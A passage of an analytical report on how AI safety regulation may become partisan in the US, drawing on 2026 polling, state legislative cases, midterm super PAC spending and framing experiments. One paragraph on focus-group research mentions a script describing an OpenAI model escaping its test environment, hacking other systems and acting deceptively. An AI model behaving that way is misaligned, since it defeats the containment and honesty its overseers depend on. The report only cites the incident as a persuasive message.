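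Other priorities divide the parties more predictably. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats favored coordinating AI policy with other countries, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it.

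### Which party voters trust on AI

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. A party that owns an issue gains votes by talking about it, and the other party gains by changing the subject. A bipartisan law is easier to pass while neither party owns the issue, because neither has to give its opponent a victory on an issue where voters already trust the opponent more.

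Polls from September 2026 differ on which party voters trust more to handle AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a *New York Times* and Siena poll in which 42% of voters chose Republicans and 40% chose Democrats, a difference within the margin of error. Rasmussen surveyed 1,074 likely voters a few days later and described a "significant advantage" for Democrats, though it gives the figures only to subscribers. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, also found a Democratic lead, with 42% of registered voters saying Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% choosing Republicans.

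The voters in the Times poll preferred Democrats on the economy, the cost of living, immigration and the deficit by 7 to 10 points, so a sample with too many Republicans would not explain the Times result. Rasmussen has a reputation for results that favor Republicans, so a consistent bias in its samples is unlikely to explain a Democratic lead. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the leads in the Times and Quinnipiac polls. If each pollster interviewed about 1,000 voters, chance would rarely separate the leads by more than 8 points.

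Wording explains part of the pattern in the other polls. When pollsters offer "neither party" as an answer, each party gets about a fifth of the public and the gap between them almost vanishes. When AP-NORC did this in late September, 23% chose Democrats, 21% Republicans and 39% neither. NBC News had found 19% for Democrats, 20% for Republicans and 33% for neither around the start of March, according to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reprinted its report. The Fox News poll of April 17–20 left almost nobody undecided, with 51% choosing Democrats and 46% Republicans (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In that poll 84% of Republicans chose their own party, compared with only about half in the AP-NORC poll.

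But the Times and Quinnipiac seem to have asked similar questions, so wording probably does not explain most of the difference between their results. Timing might explain more of it. The Times published its poll on September 15, just as warnings from AI company insiders were making news and Trump was attacking those insiders. Rasmussen began interviewing the next day. If the dispute reduced trust in Republicans, only the later polls would show it. AP-NORC interviewed later still and found almost no gap, which is evidence against a large, lasting change. Neither party seems to have had a clear advantage on the issue before the election, and many people with no firm view probably picked a party because a pollster asked them to. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

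Views become much more partisan when the question names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight.

### Why majority support may not produce a law

Many people want AI rules but don't care very much about them. When Navigator asked which five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI. That was three times the share in December 2025 and about the same as the share for crime or taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. Quinnipiac found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Far fewer are likely to reject a candidate over AI if they otherwise like that candidate, so a senator can vote against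 a popular AI bill with little electoral risk.

People also hold their opinions about AI loosely and may change them. When Puck (2026) surveyed voters in July, 22% were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, while only 9% were unsure about his handling of the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two survey waves, which were about four months apart and had mostly the same respondents. Support for regulation seems steadier, since the share answering "too little" barely changed, but that support has not yet faced a long campaign against a particular bill.

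Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads them, especially if it mentions safety. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 86% agreed. The question included no drawbacks and no explanation of how the switch would work. When respondents to the same survey had to choose between government-led and company-led standards, 62% chose government-led ones.

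Advocacy groups paid for several of the most favorable polls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Public Citizen (2026) cites a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 75% of voters in both parties supported an option that would keep tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, then asked whether their leaders should support it. In response, 71% wanted their leaders to oppose the bill, though some of that opposition was surely to Trump.

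A sponsor's interest doesn't make a poll's results wrong, and the AI Policy Institute publishes its full question wording. Its sampling is a greater reason for caution, because it recruits from online panels that anyone can join. In its survey, concern about AI rose from 41% among the youngest voters to 73% among the oldest. AP-NORC and Annenberg, which draw random samples, both found more worry among young adults than among older ones. The surveys asked different questions, but the opt-in panel may also have misrepresented young voters' views.

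### The example of gun background checks

Support for a policy can fall sharply once it becomes a specific bill, as it did with background checks for gun buyers. In January 2013, Gallup found that 91% of Americans would require checks for all gun sales. After a background-check proposal failed in the Senate that April, Gallup found that 65% thought it should have passed. A Pew survey found that about half of Republicans were relieved or very happy that it had failed. The principle was the same, but people were now judging a bill that Democratic leaders had promoted and most Republican senators had opposed.

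Support fell again when people voted on the policy directly. In 2016, Maine voters rejected a ballot measure to require checks on most private gun sales, with 48% in favor. Nevada voters passed a similar measure with just over 50%. Opponents also cared more about the issue. Pew found in 2013 that nearly a quarter of people who put gun rights first had given money to a group active on gun policy, compared with about one in twenty of those who put gun control first.

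Congress eventually passed a much smaller measure after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022. The law included closer checks on gun buyers under 21, and 15 Republican senators and 14 Republican representatives voted for it. Federal law still does not require checks on buyers in all private sales.

If Republican support for AI regulation fell by half as much as support for background checks did between the January and April polls, the 53 to 61% in the more balanced surveys would become roughly 40 to 48%. But millions of gun owners saw background checks as a threat and belonged to an organization that could mobilize them, whereas only 9% of Republicans in Annenberg's summer survey thought the government had done too much to regulate AI. For now, a Republican senator who votes for an AI safety law therefore has few angry voters to fear.

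## How a new issue becomes attached to one party

Few voters will read an AI safety bill, and people often judge proposals on new and technical subjects by who supports them. Signals of where a party or its leaders stand, which political scientists call party cues, can turn an issue on which Democrats and Republicans hold similar views into one party's cause within a decade or two.

### From leaders to voters to interest groups

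Suppose Congress takes up a bill that would make AI companies report serious incidents within 72 hours. A well-known Democratic senator champions it, and Republican leaders call it a burden on business. Reporters cover the disagreement because it is easier to explain than the details of incident reporting. A Republican voter who had no opinion hears that her party's leaders oppose the bill, which is an in-party cue, and assumes they have a reason. She may also take the Democratic senator's support, an out-party cue, as a sign that the bill is probably a bad idea.

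Interest groups then choose sides. A trade association that opposes the bill gives money to the party that will block it, and groups that support the bill work with the other party. Donors and activists come to expect candidates to share their position, and a politician who departs from it risks losing the next primary. This makes it hard for leaders to compromise, even when they want to.

*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that political elites often drive this kind of split, and that people rely on elite cues especially on issues like climate, where most of the public can't check the science. Most people can't check the science of AI safety either. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people who follow politics closely pick up the most cues, so they tend to divide first. The process can stall if a party's leaders disagree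 with one another, because its voters then hear cues in both directions, or if the news ignores the issue, because they then hear none.

### Climate change

In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As late as 1997, slightly under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The gap between the parties grew from about 11 points in 2001 to 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2010, when roughly 70% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said the effects had begun.

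Some of the partisan split over global warming began in the fall of 1997, when President Bill Clinton's administration publicized the issue before the Kyoto climate conference. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after that campaign. The national average hardly changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on whether warming was happening grew from about 5 points to about 18. Nearly all of the change came from Democrats moving toward Clinton's position.

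Republican politicians took longer to settle on a position on climate change. John McCain ran for president in 2008 on a plan to cap carbon emissions, and eight House Republicans voted for a bill to do so in 2009. Bob Inglis, a Republican representative from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010, though he had broken with his party on other issues too. Oil and gas donors came to give overwhelmingly to Republicans, and environmental groups mostly endorsed Democrats.

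Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether politicians' appearances in the news help explain why Republicans became more skeptical of climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly measure starting in 1986. They used software to measure cues from party leaders and other possible influences in news coverage. Skepticism, including among Republican supporters, rose and fell with the cues, especially those from Democrats. A survey experiment with 3,000 Americans further supported their view that Democratic leaders had provoked a backlash.

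The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, uses the same idea to criticize the common explanation that a denial campaign misled Republican voters. It argues that even mainstream conservative outlets had a mixed record on climate, and that Republicans mostly heard warnings from politicians whose other views they rejected. The two explanations are compatible, because organized skeptics could have supplied arguments to people who already wanted to disagree with Democrats. Poll trends cannot cleanly separate the two effects, because Democrats tended to talk about climate when they were pushing bills, which is also when Republican leaders attacked them.

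Elite cues do not explain every dispute about science. Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If the parties divide over AI safety, the division will probably be more like the one over climate, because few people's views about frontier models come from their upbringing.

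Political leaders shape public opinion, but they also respond to events. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analyzed congressional floor speeches from 1996 to 2015 and found that the parties' climate agenda shifted with news stories and outside events, for better and for worse. A serious AI incident could therefore bring the parties together or give them something new to disagree about.

The out-party result is awkward for supporters of AI safety regulation. From January, Democratic committee chairs can put the subject in the news whenever they like. But the more prominent Democratic leaders make it, the more Republican voters may come to see it as a Democratic cause.

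### Four triggers in early AI legislation

Legislators can divide over an issue before the public has noticed it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies how state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had a settled position on it. It proposes four "partisan triggers", features of a bill or of the debate around it that can lead legislators to think along party lines.

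The way sponsors describe the problem can attach an AI bill to one party. They can describe hiring software as secretive or as racially biased, and the second description brings in an older argument between the parties. The policy tool, which can range from a notice to consumers to a ban that a state agency enforces, also matters. The stakeholders who testify and lobby matter too, because legislators judge which party a bill belongs to by which business groups, civil rights groups and professors are involved.

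The remaining trigger is the policy area in which a bill is placed. Criminal justice and insurance each have their own committees, lobbyists and long-running disputes, and an AI bill in either area can get drawn into those disputes. Because AI affects many policy areas, sponsors can pick one where the parties fight less. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", a "subsystem" being the academic term for a policy area and the people who work in it.

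A December 2021 survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Respondents from the two parties agreed on general concerns but disagreed about formal regulation, the police and the military.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support data privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
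| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Of all respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Among Republicans, 53% wanted the government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8% would have left companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building government expertise in AI. Overall, 45% of respondents supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant gap between the parties. This requirement is fairly close to what the later state safety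 laws do.

Legislators also ranked groups by how important it was to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on ethical questions both parties ranked academics second on average out of seven groups. This suggests that expert witnesses can reassure both sides.

### How the triggers worked in three states

Idaho's case began with software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In 2019 Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, proposed that anyone using such a tool should have to show that it was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that the software could lead to racial discrimination. Another representative denied that the tools were racially biased, and a spokesman for the state's defense attorneys called the danger theoretical. He said the existing bail system was already unfair to people without money.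 The bill narrowly got out of committee.

Chaney changed his argument during the hearing. He said his main worry was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor, and "at a minimum we need transparency". He then agreed to amend the bill, and the new version dropped the requirement to prove the absence of bias and instead opened all documents about the tools to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed it unanimously.

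Industry support also helped the bill. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, played a central part in drafting it, because risk tools that free more defendants without bail threaten its members' income. Republicans who might have resisted a civil rights measure therefore had an established industry asking for it. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used for Medicaid decisions. This interested some of the bill's opponents because it shifted the debate from crime to the state's use of AI in general.

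In 2019, Illinois passed a mild law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. The bill had support from both parties and met almost no opposition. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. It carried no penalties, and one Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. The amendment changed both the problem definition and the policy tool, so it is unclear which change lost their votes.

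A 2021 Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Under the bill, insurers would test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations were among the witnesses who opposed it or asked for large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations supported it. No academics testified. Republicans and Democrats had taken these sides over insurance long before AI became an issue.

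A year later the same state passed a tougher law with more Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The new law paused new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools, set temporary rules, and created a group to work out permanent ones. All six academics who testified supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Police, the likely users of the software, were not united, and a police chiefs' representative favored the pause. Including schools also kept the debate from becoming just another argument about policing.

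The Colorado cases show that a strong policy tool does not always divide the parties. The facial recognition law restricted what public agencies could buy, and some Republicans voted for it. Republicans united against the insurance bill, although it required insurers to do little more than examine themselves. This suggests that who opposes an AI safety bill can affect whether the parties divide over it as much as what the bill requires.

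### How far the study can be trusted

Only 2% of the legislators contacted responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California took part. Only about 43 Democrats answered, so chance could shift a Democratic percentage by 15 points in either direction. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the small gaps elsewhere in the table.

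The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any bill that a trigger killed in committee. They may therefore make bipartisan agreement look easier than it was. The triggers also tend to occur together. Colorado's insurance bill involved an argument about race, faced united industry opposition, had no academic witnesses and fell in a policy area where the parties had long been divided. No one can tell from a single vote how much each factor contributed.

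The study also covers only events before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. None of the four laws concerned catastrophic risk, and AI developers had barely begun to lobby the states. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus". Some Republicans may have accepted a light rule to avoid a stricter one, while some Democrats accepted it as a first step. Those two groups can vote together on one bill and then split over the next, as happened in Illinois.

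### Biden's executive order and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report the training to the federal government and share the results of safety tests. The order also covered algorithmic discrimination, worker protections, visas for AI specialists, and federal hiring of AI experts.

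Several of these subjects had already divided the parties. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of legislators, Republicans gave much less support than Democrats to skilled immigration and to building government expertise, and racial discrimination was central to the party-line vote in Colorado. A Republican could therefore dislike Biden's order without having any view on whether companies should test models' ability to help with bioweapons. Combining these subjects in one document made administrative sense, but it tied safety testing to causes already associated with Democrats.

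In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in a document that canceled dozens of Biden's actions. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

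Safety advocates disagree about how much damage this did. Some think the order turned a fairly neutral subject into one that Republicans felt they had to oppose. Others, who were meeting Republican congressional staff in 2025, found them open to reducing catastrophic risks and waiting to hear the administration's position. The second view fits the events somewhat better. A bulk revocation is weak evidence of opposition to any one provision, and the administration kept a body that tests AI models, though it dropped "safety" from the name. State laws passed since then have also reused the 10²⁶ threshold.

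### Partisan labels for AI safety

One of the two main ways opponents have attacked safety advocates is by calling them left-wing. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in early 2026, he called the company "radical left, woke". This gave Republicans a direct party cue that a company known for its interest in safety is on the other side.

The other attack is that safety rules serve the companies that ask for them. Regulatory capture means a company shaping regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting paperwork requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing this strategy through fear-mongering. The charge isn't tied to one party. Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on the technology industry, is not aligned with Sacks, but it also notes critics who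 think Anthropic's preferred policies would benefit its business. Democrats, who now trust AI companies less than Republicans do, could find the argument persuasive too.

Voters so far show little sign of having accepted either label. Republicans and Democrats still rate Anthropic almost equally, and most Republicans still want more regulation. Trump also changed his tone on AI risk several times in the fall of 2026, which makes it hard for voters to take cues from him.

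Republican voters also hear criticism of AI companies from their own side. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require testing of advanced AI systems before release. That October the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists agree that it is safe. Susan Rice, President Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it.

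Religious leaders are another source of cues on AI. In May 2025, Pope Leo XIV named AI as one reason he chose his papal name, and two evangelical pastors with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to the president urging caution in developing it. Many national Republicans depend on evangelical churches for votes, while few depend on environmental groups. If pastors keep raising the subject, a Republican who supports safety rules will have some political protection within the party that Bob Inglis lacked on climate.

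### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Campaign money shows whether interest groups have settled into one coalition. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes how two networks of these committees fought over AI in 2026. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

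Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. The figures below, from Citation Needed, show their spending through early July, after most of the large primary fights.

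| Spending to early July 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.0 million | $0 |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $0.1 million |

A single Democratic primary makes the two networks look more partisan in the table than they were. In that primary, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, essentially all its spending against Democrats. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million. On either figure, Public First had spent more on Republicans than on Democrats across its other races.

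Leading the Future defeated Bores, the candidate it had chosen to make an example of, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, a Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted safety rules. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded after the June primaries that candidates who favored such rules were "far from silenced".

Both networks then became more cautious. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, Sledge found. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans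 backed by either network lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites.

Larger figures in news coverage usually combine AI with cryptocurrency. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the candidates these industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. AI super PACs spent only $79 million of the $250 million, across 68 seats. Crypto groups spent the rest, with $125.5 million going to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Because this money came from crypto groups, its Republican tilt is poor evidence about AI donors.

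Win rates can also mislead. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto groups spread small sums among candidates who were sure to win, which improved the groups' record without changing any result. Leading the Future's spending in safe seats could have the same effect. Its defeats are also hard to interpret, because Republicans lost heavily across the country and many of the losing candidates it backed would have lost without any AI money.

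Much of the advertising probably taught voters little about which party stands for AI safety. In Texas, where the money went to both parties but mostly to Republicans, The Texas Tribune (2026) found that some ads never mentioned AI. Such ads may help elect a friendly legislator, but they give voters no cue about AI.

The results could still make AI more partisan inside Congress. Public First had tried to build a group of Republicans who favor safeguards, but Republican losses in close races left it with fewer possible allies. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Donors who decide that supporting both parties achieved little may give mainly to whichever party offers them more of what they want.

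### Which triggers have fired

National leaders are divided most clearly over policy tools. Republicans in Congress have tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory federal rules, while Democratic leaders want new duties on developers. Republican state legislators in the survey from 2021 and 2022 also preferred lighter rules, but most Republican voters do not. Some Republican legislators may still accept a mild law that only requires companies to publish their plans.

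How people define the problem of AI safety has partly become partisan. Biden's executive order covered both catastrophic risk and discrimination, and Republican attacks on "woke" AI kept the two linked. Considered separately from discrimination, the danger that a model might help someone make a nerve agent isn't obviously associated with either party. Hawley and Bannon can warn about it without sounding like Democrats, much as Chaney could ask for transparency in Idaho.

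Stakeholders in AI safety have not yet divided along party lines. Wealthy companies finance both sides, each side supports candidates in both parties, and religious conservatives are among the industry's critics. In Colorado's insurance fight, by contrast, a united industry faced a united group of progressive organizations. The lack of a partisan divide among stakeholders is the biggest difference from climate politics after 2010, but a few large donors could end it by changing whom they fund.

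AI safety is not yet tied to a single policy area, but data centers may change that. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. A campaign about their electricity and water use could move AI into environmental policy, where the parties have been far apart for years. For now, opposition to data centers seems too broad to belong to one party. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night they elected the new Congress.

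## What framing can and cannot change

Framing means presenting an issue in terms of one consideration, such as child safety, rather than another, such as national security. Sponsors of an AI safety bill can change their arguments far more easily than they can change the Senate or the president's mind, so advocates spend a lot of effort looking for persuasive arguments. Experiments on other issues suggest that a good argument shifts opinion a little and that a party leader's position often shifts it more. It is much less certain that either kind of shift produces laws.

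### Argument, messenger and policy

People use "framing" loosely for changes to the argument, the messenger and the policy itself. Suppose researchers want to measure support for the bill that makes developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. To test an argument, they would show everyone the same bill and sponsor, but randomly give some people a paragraph about danger to children and others a paragraph about foreign attackers. To test a messenger, they would keep the paragraph the same but name Republican Senator Josh Hawley as the sponsor for half the sample and a Democrat for the rest. To test the policy, they would keep the paragraph and sponsor the same but change the deadline to 15 days for some people.

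Campaign material usually changes the messenger, the argument and the policy all at once. If an advertisement shows a Republican veteran calling for limits on chip sales to China, and Republicans like it better than one in which a Democratic professor argues for safety testing, the comparison can't show whether the veteran, the mention of China or the chip limits made the difference. Sponsors need to know which it was. They can change the argument without changing the policy, but they have to find and persuade a new messenger, and a new policy may no longer do what they wanted.

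### Experiments on AI regulation itself

There are few randomized studies of support for AI regulation. No published experiment appears to have varied which party endorses an AI safety bill, or to have compared support with and without an argument about China. Those two tests would probably be the most useful to sponsors in 2027.

The best recent evidence is about policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary policies with randomly varied features. Across seven countries, including the United States and China, people on average preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones, whatever the AI was used for. But the main result pools all seven countries, so it is weak evidence of what would win over American Republicans.

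*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public, though it doesn't show whether such talk diverts funding or officials' attention. A second experiment, with 1,200 Americans, compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about AI catastrophe. The fearful message raised people's sense of the risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. The hopeful message raised support for regulation most, partly because it made people think regulation could work.

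Advocates also rely on message tests that are less rigorous or measure something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover to their own lives. But it largely assumes that mobilizing people about jobs will help win their support for safety frameworks, which is a different outcome.

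Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The first script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

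The company's conclusion that a real example made the difference is plausible, but the second script also admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. Those changes could have contributed too, and focus groups are too small to estimate an effect. A more useful result may be that participants in the first round supported six specific policies, including incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

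### Recasting the argument

Few studies test arguments about AI, so most of the evidence comes from environmental policy. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) drew on research showing that American liberals put more weight on preventing harm, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. They found that environmental videos and newspaper opinion pieces were mostly about harm, so they tried an argument about purity.

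In one experiment, 308 people recruited through Craigslist each read one of three randomly assigned texts. One described the harm people do to nature, with a picture of a forest cut to stumps. Another described contamination, with a picture of someone drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties. Conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read about harm, and the gap between liberals and conservatives largely disappeared. On support for environmental laws, the difference between the two messages was 0.56 points.

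Compared with the neckties, though, the contamination message raised conservatives' support for environmental laws by only 0.29 points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Much of the apparent gain came from how poorly the harm message did. The sample also leaned left. The "conservatives" in these comparisons, defined as people one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, score about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). That is barely right of center and far from a typical Republican primary voter.

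Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, got a more discouraging result with a larger sample. In two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans, they justified climate policy by its effect on climate risk, the economy, community life or health. They measured support for government policy, willingness to change one's own behavior, and willingness to act as an environmentally minded citizen. None of the alternative justifications reliably increased these more than the usual argument about climate risk. Among people who didn't think climate change was serious, some of the estimated effects on policy support were negative, though they could have been due to chance.

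A considerable share of those skeptics still supported government climate policy. This resembles the Engagious finding about catastrophe and suggests that sponsors may not need to convince everyone of the danger before asking them to support a rule.

### Changing the messenger

Donald Trump has often taken both sides of an issue, which gave political scientists an unusually good test of party loyalty. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) tested how Republicans responded to real statements by Trump, some liberal and some conservative, on subjects such as the minimum wage. Many followed him in either direction, though firm conservative principles should have kept them from following him to the left. Those most likely to follow him knew little about politics, were strong Republicans, approved of Trump, or called themselves conservative.

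This means Trump's position on AI safety could matter more to many Republican voters than any argument about child safety. That influence could also work in favor of regulation. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) tested whether immigration speeches by Trump and Barack Obama affected listeners more in the leader's own voice than in an actor's. The leader's voice had a greater effect only when he gave his own party a message it did not expect. A Republican leader who calls for mandatory testing would therefore probably persuade more Republicans than a Democrat giving the same speech.

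Party loyalty does not stop arguments from persuading people, though. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 issues. The survey, in September 2021, covered more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. On each issue, people saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives the example of a message telling Trump voters that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence.

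The leader's position often changed people's views more than the argument did, but the argument worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of Republicans support an incident-reporting bill, that news of Trump's opposition lowers that by ten points, and that a good argument raises it by three. Support would be 58% with the argument alone, 45% with Trump's opposition alone, and 48% with both, so the argument still adds three points but doesn't make up for the loss. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reran the analysis and confirmed the results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*.

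Experts and bipartisan groups may avoid some of the loss. Flores, Cole and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in seven countries for *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (2022). They attributed the same pandemic policies to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. The figures below are averages on a seven-point scale from opposition to support.

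| Who proposed the policy | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the respondent's side | 1.00 |
| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| A bipartisan coalition | 0.93 |
| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 |

People liked a bipartisan proposal about as much as one from their own side, which is encouraging for a bill sponsored by Hawley and a Democrat. But the policy mattered more than who proposed it. A plan that emphasized public health averaged 1.26, while one that emphasized the economy averaged 0.49, a gap more than twice as wide as any in the table.

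Appeals to experts work only if the experts seem nonpartisan, and government experts may not. The Environmental Protection Agency defended spraying citrus crops with antibiotics in much the same way under Trump and under Biden. In an experiment with 5,566 people, Stalinski (2025) kept the scientific argument the same but told each person about only one of the two administrations. Support for the spraying was 26% lower when that administration was the other party's. A federal AI testing office could have the same problem every time the presidency passes to the other party.

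Voters may also discount a party's position if they think someone paid for it. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three survey experiments that a party's endorsement had much less influence when people learned that lobbyists and donors had shaped it. Supporters of AI safety rules could point to the investors who fund Leading the Future, and opponents could point to Anthropic's money on the other side.

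### Why the results conflict

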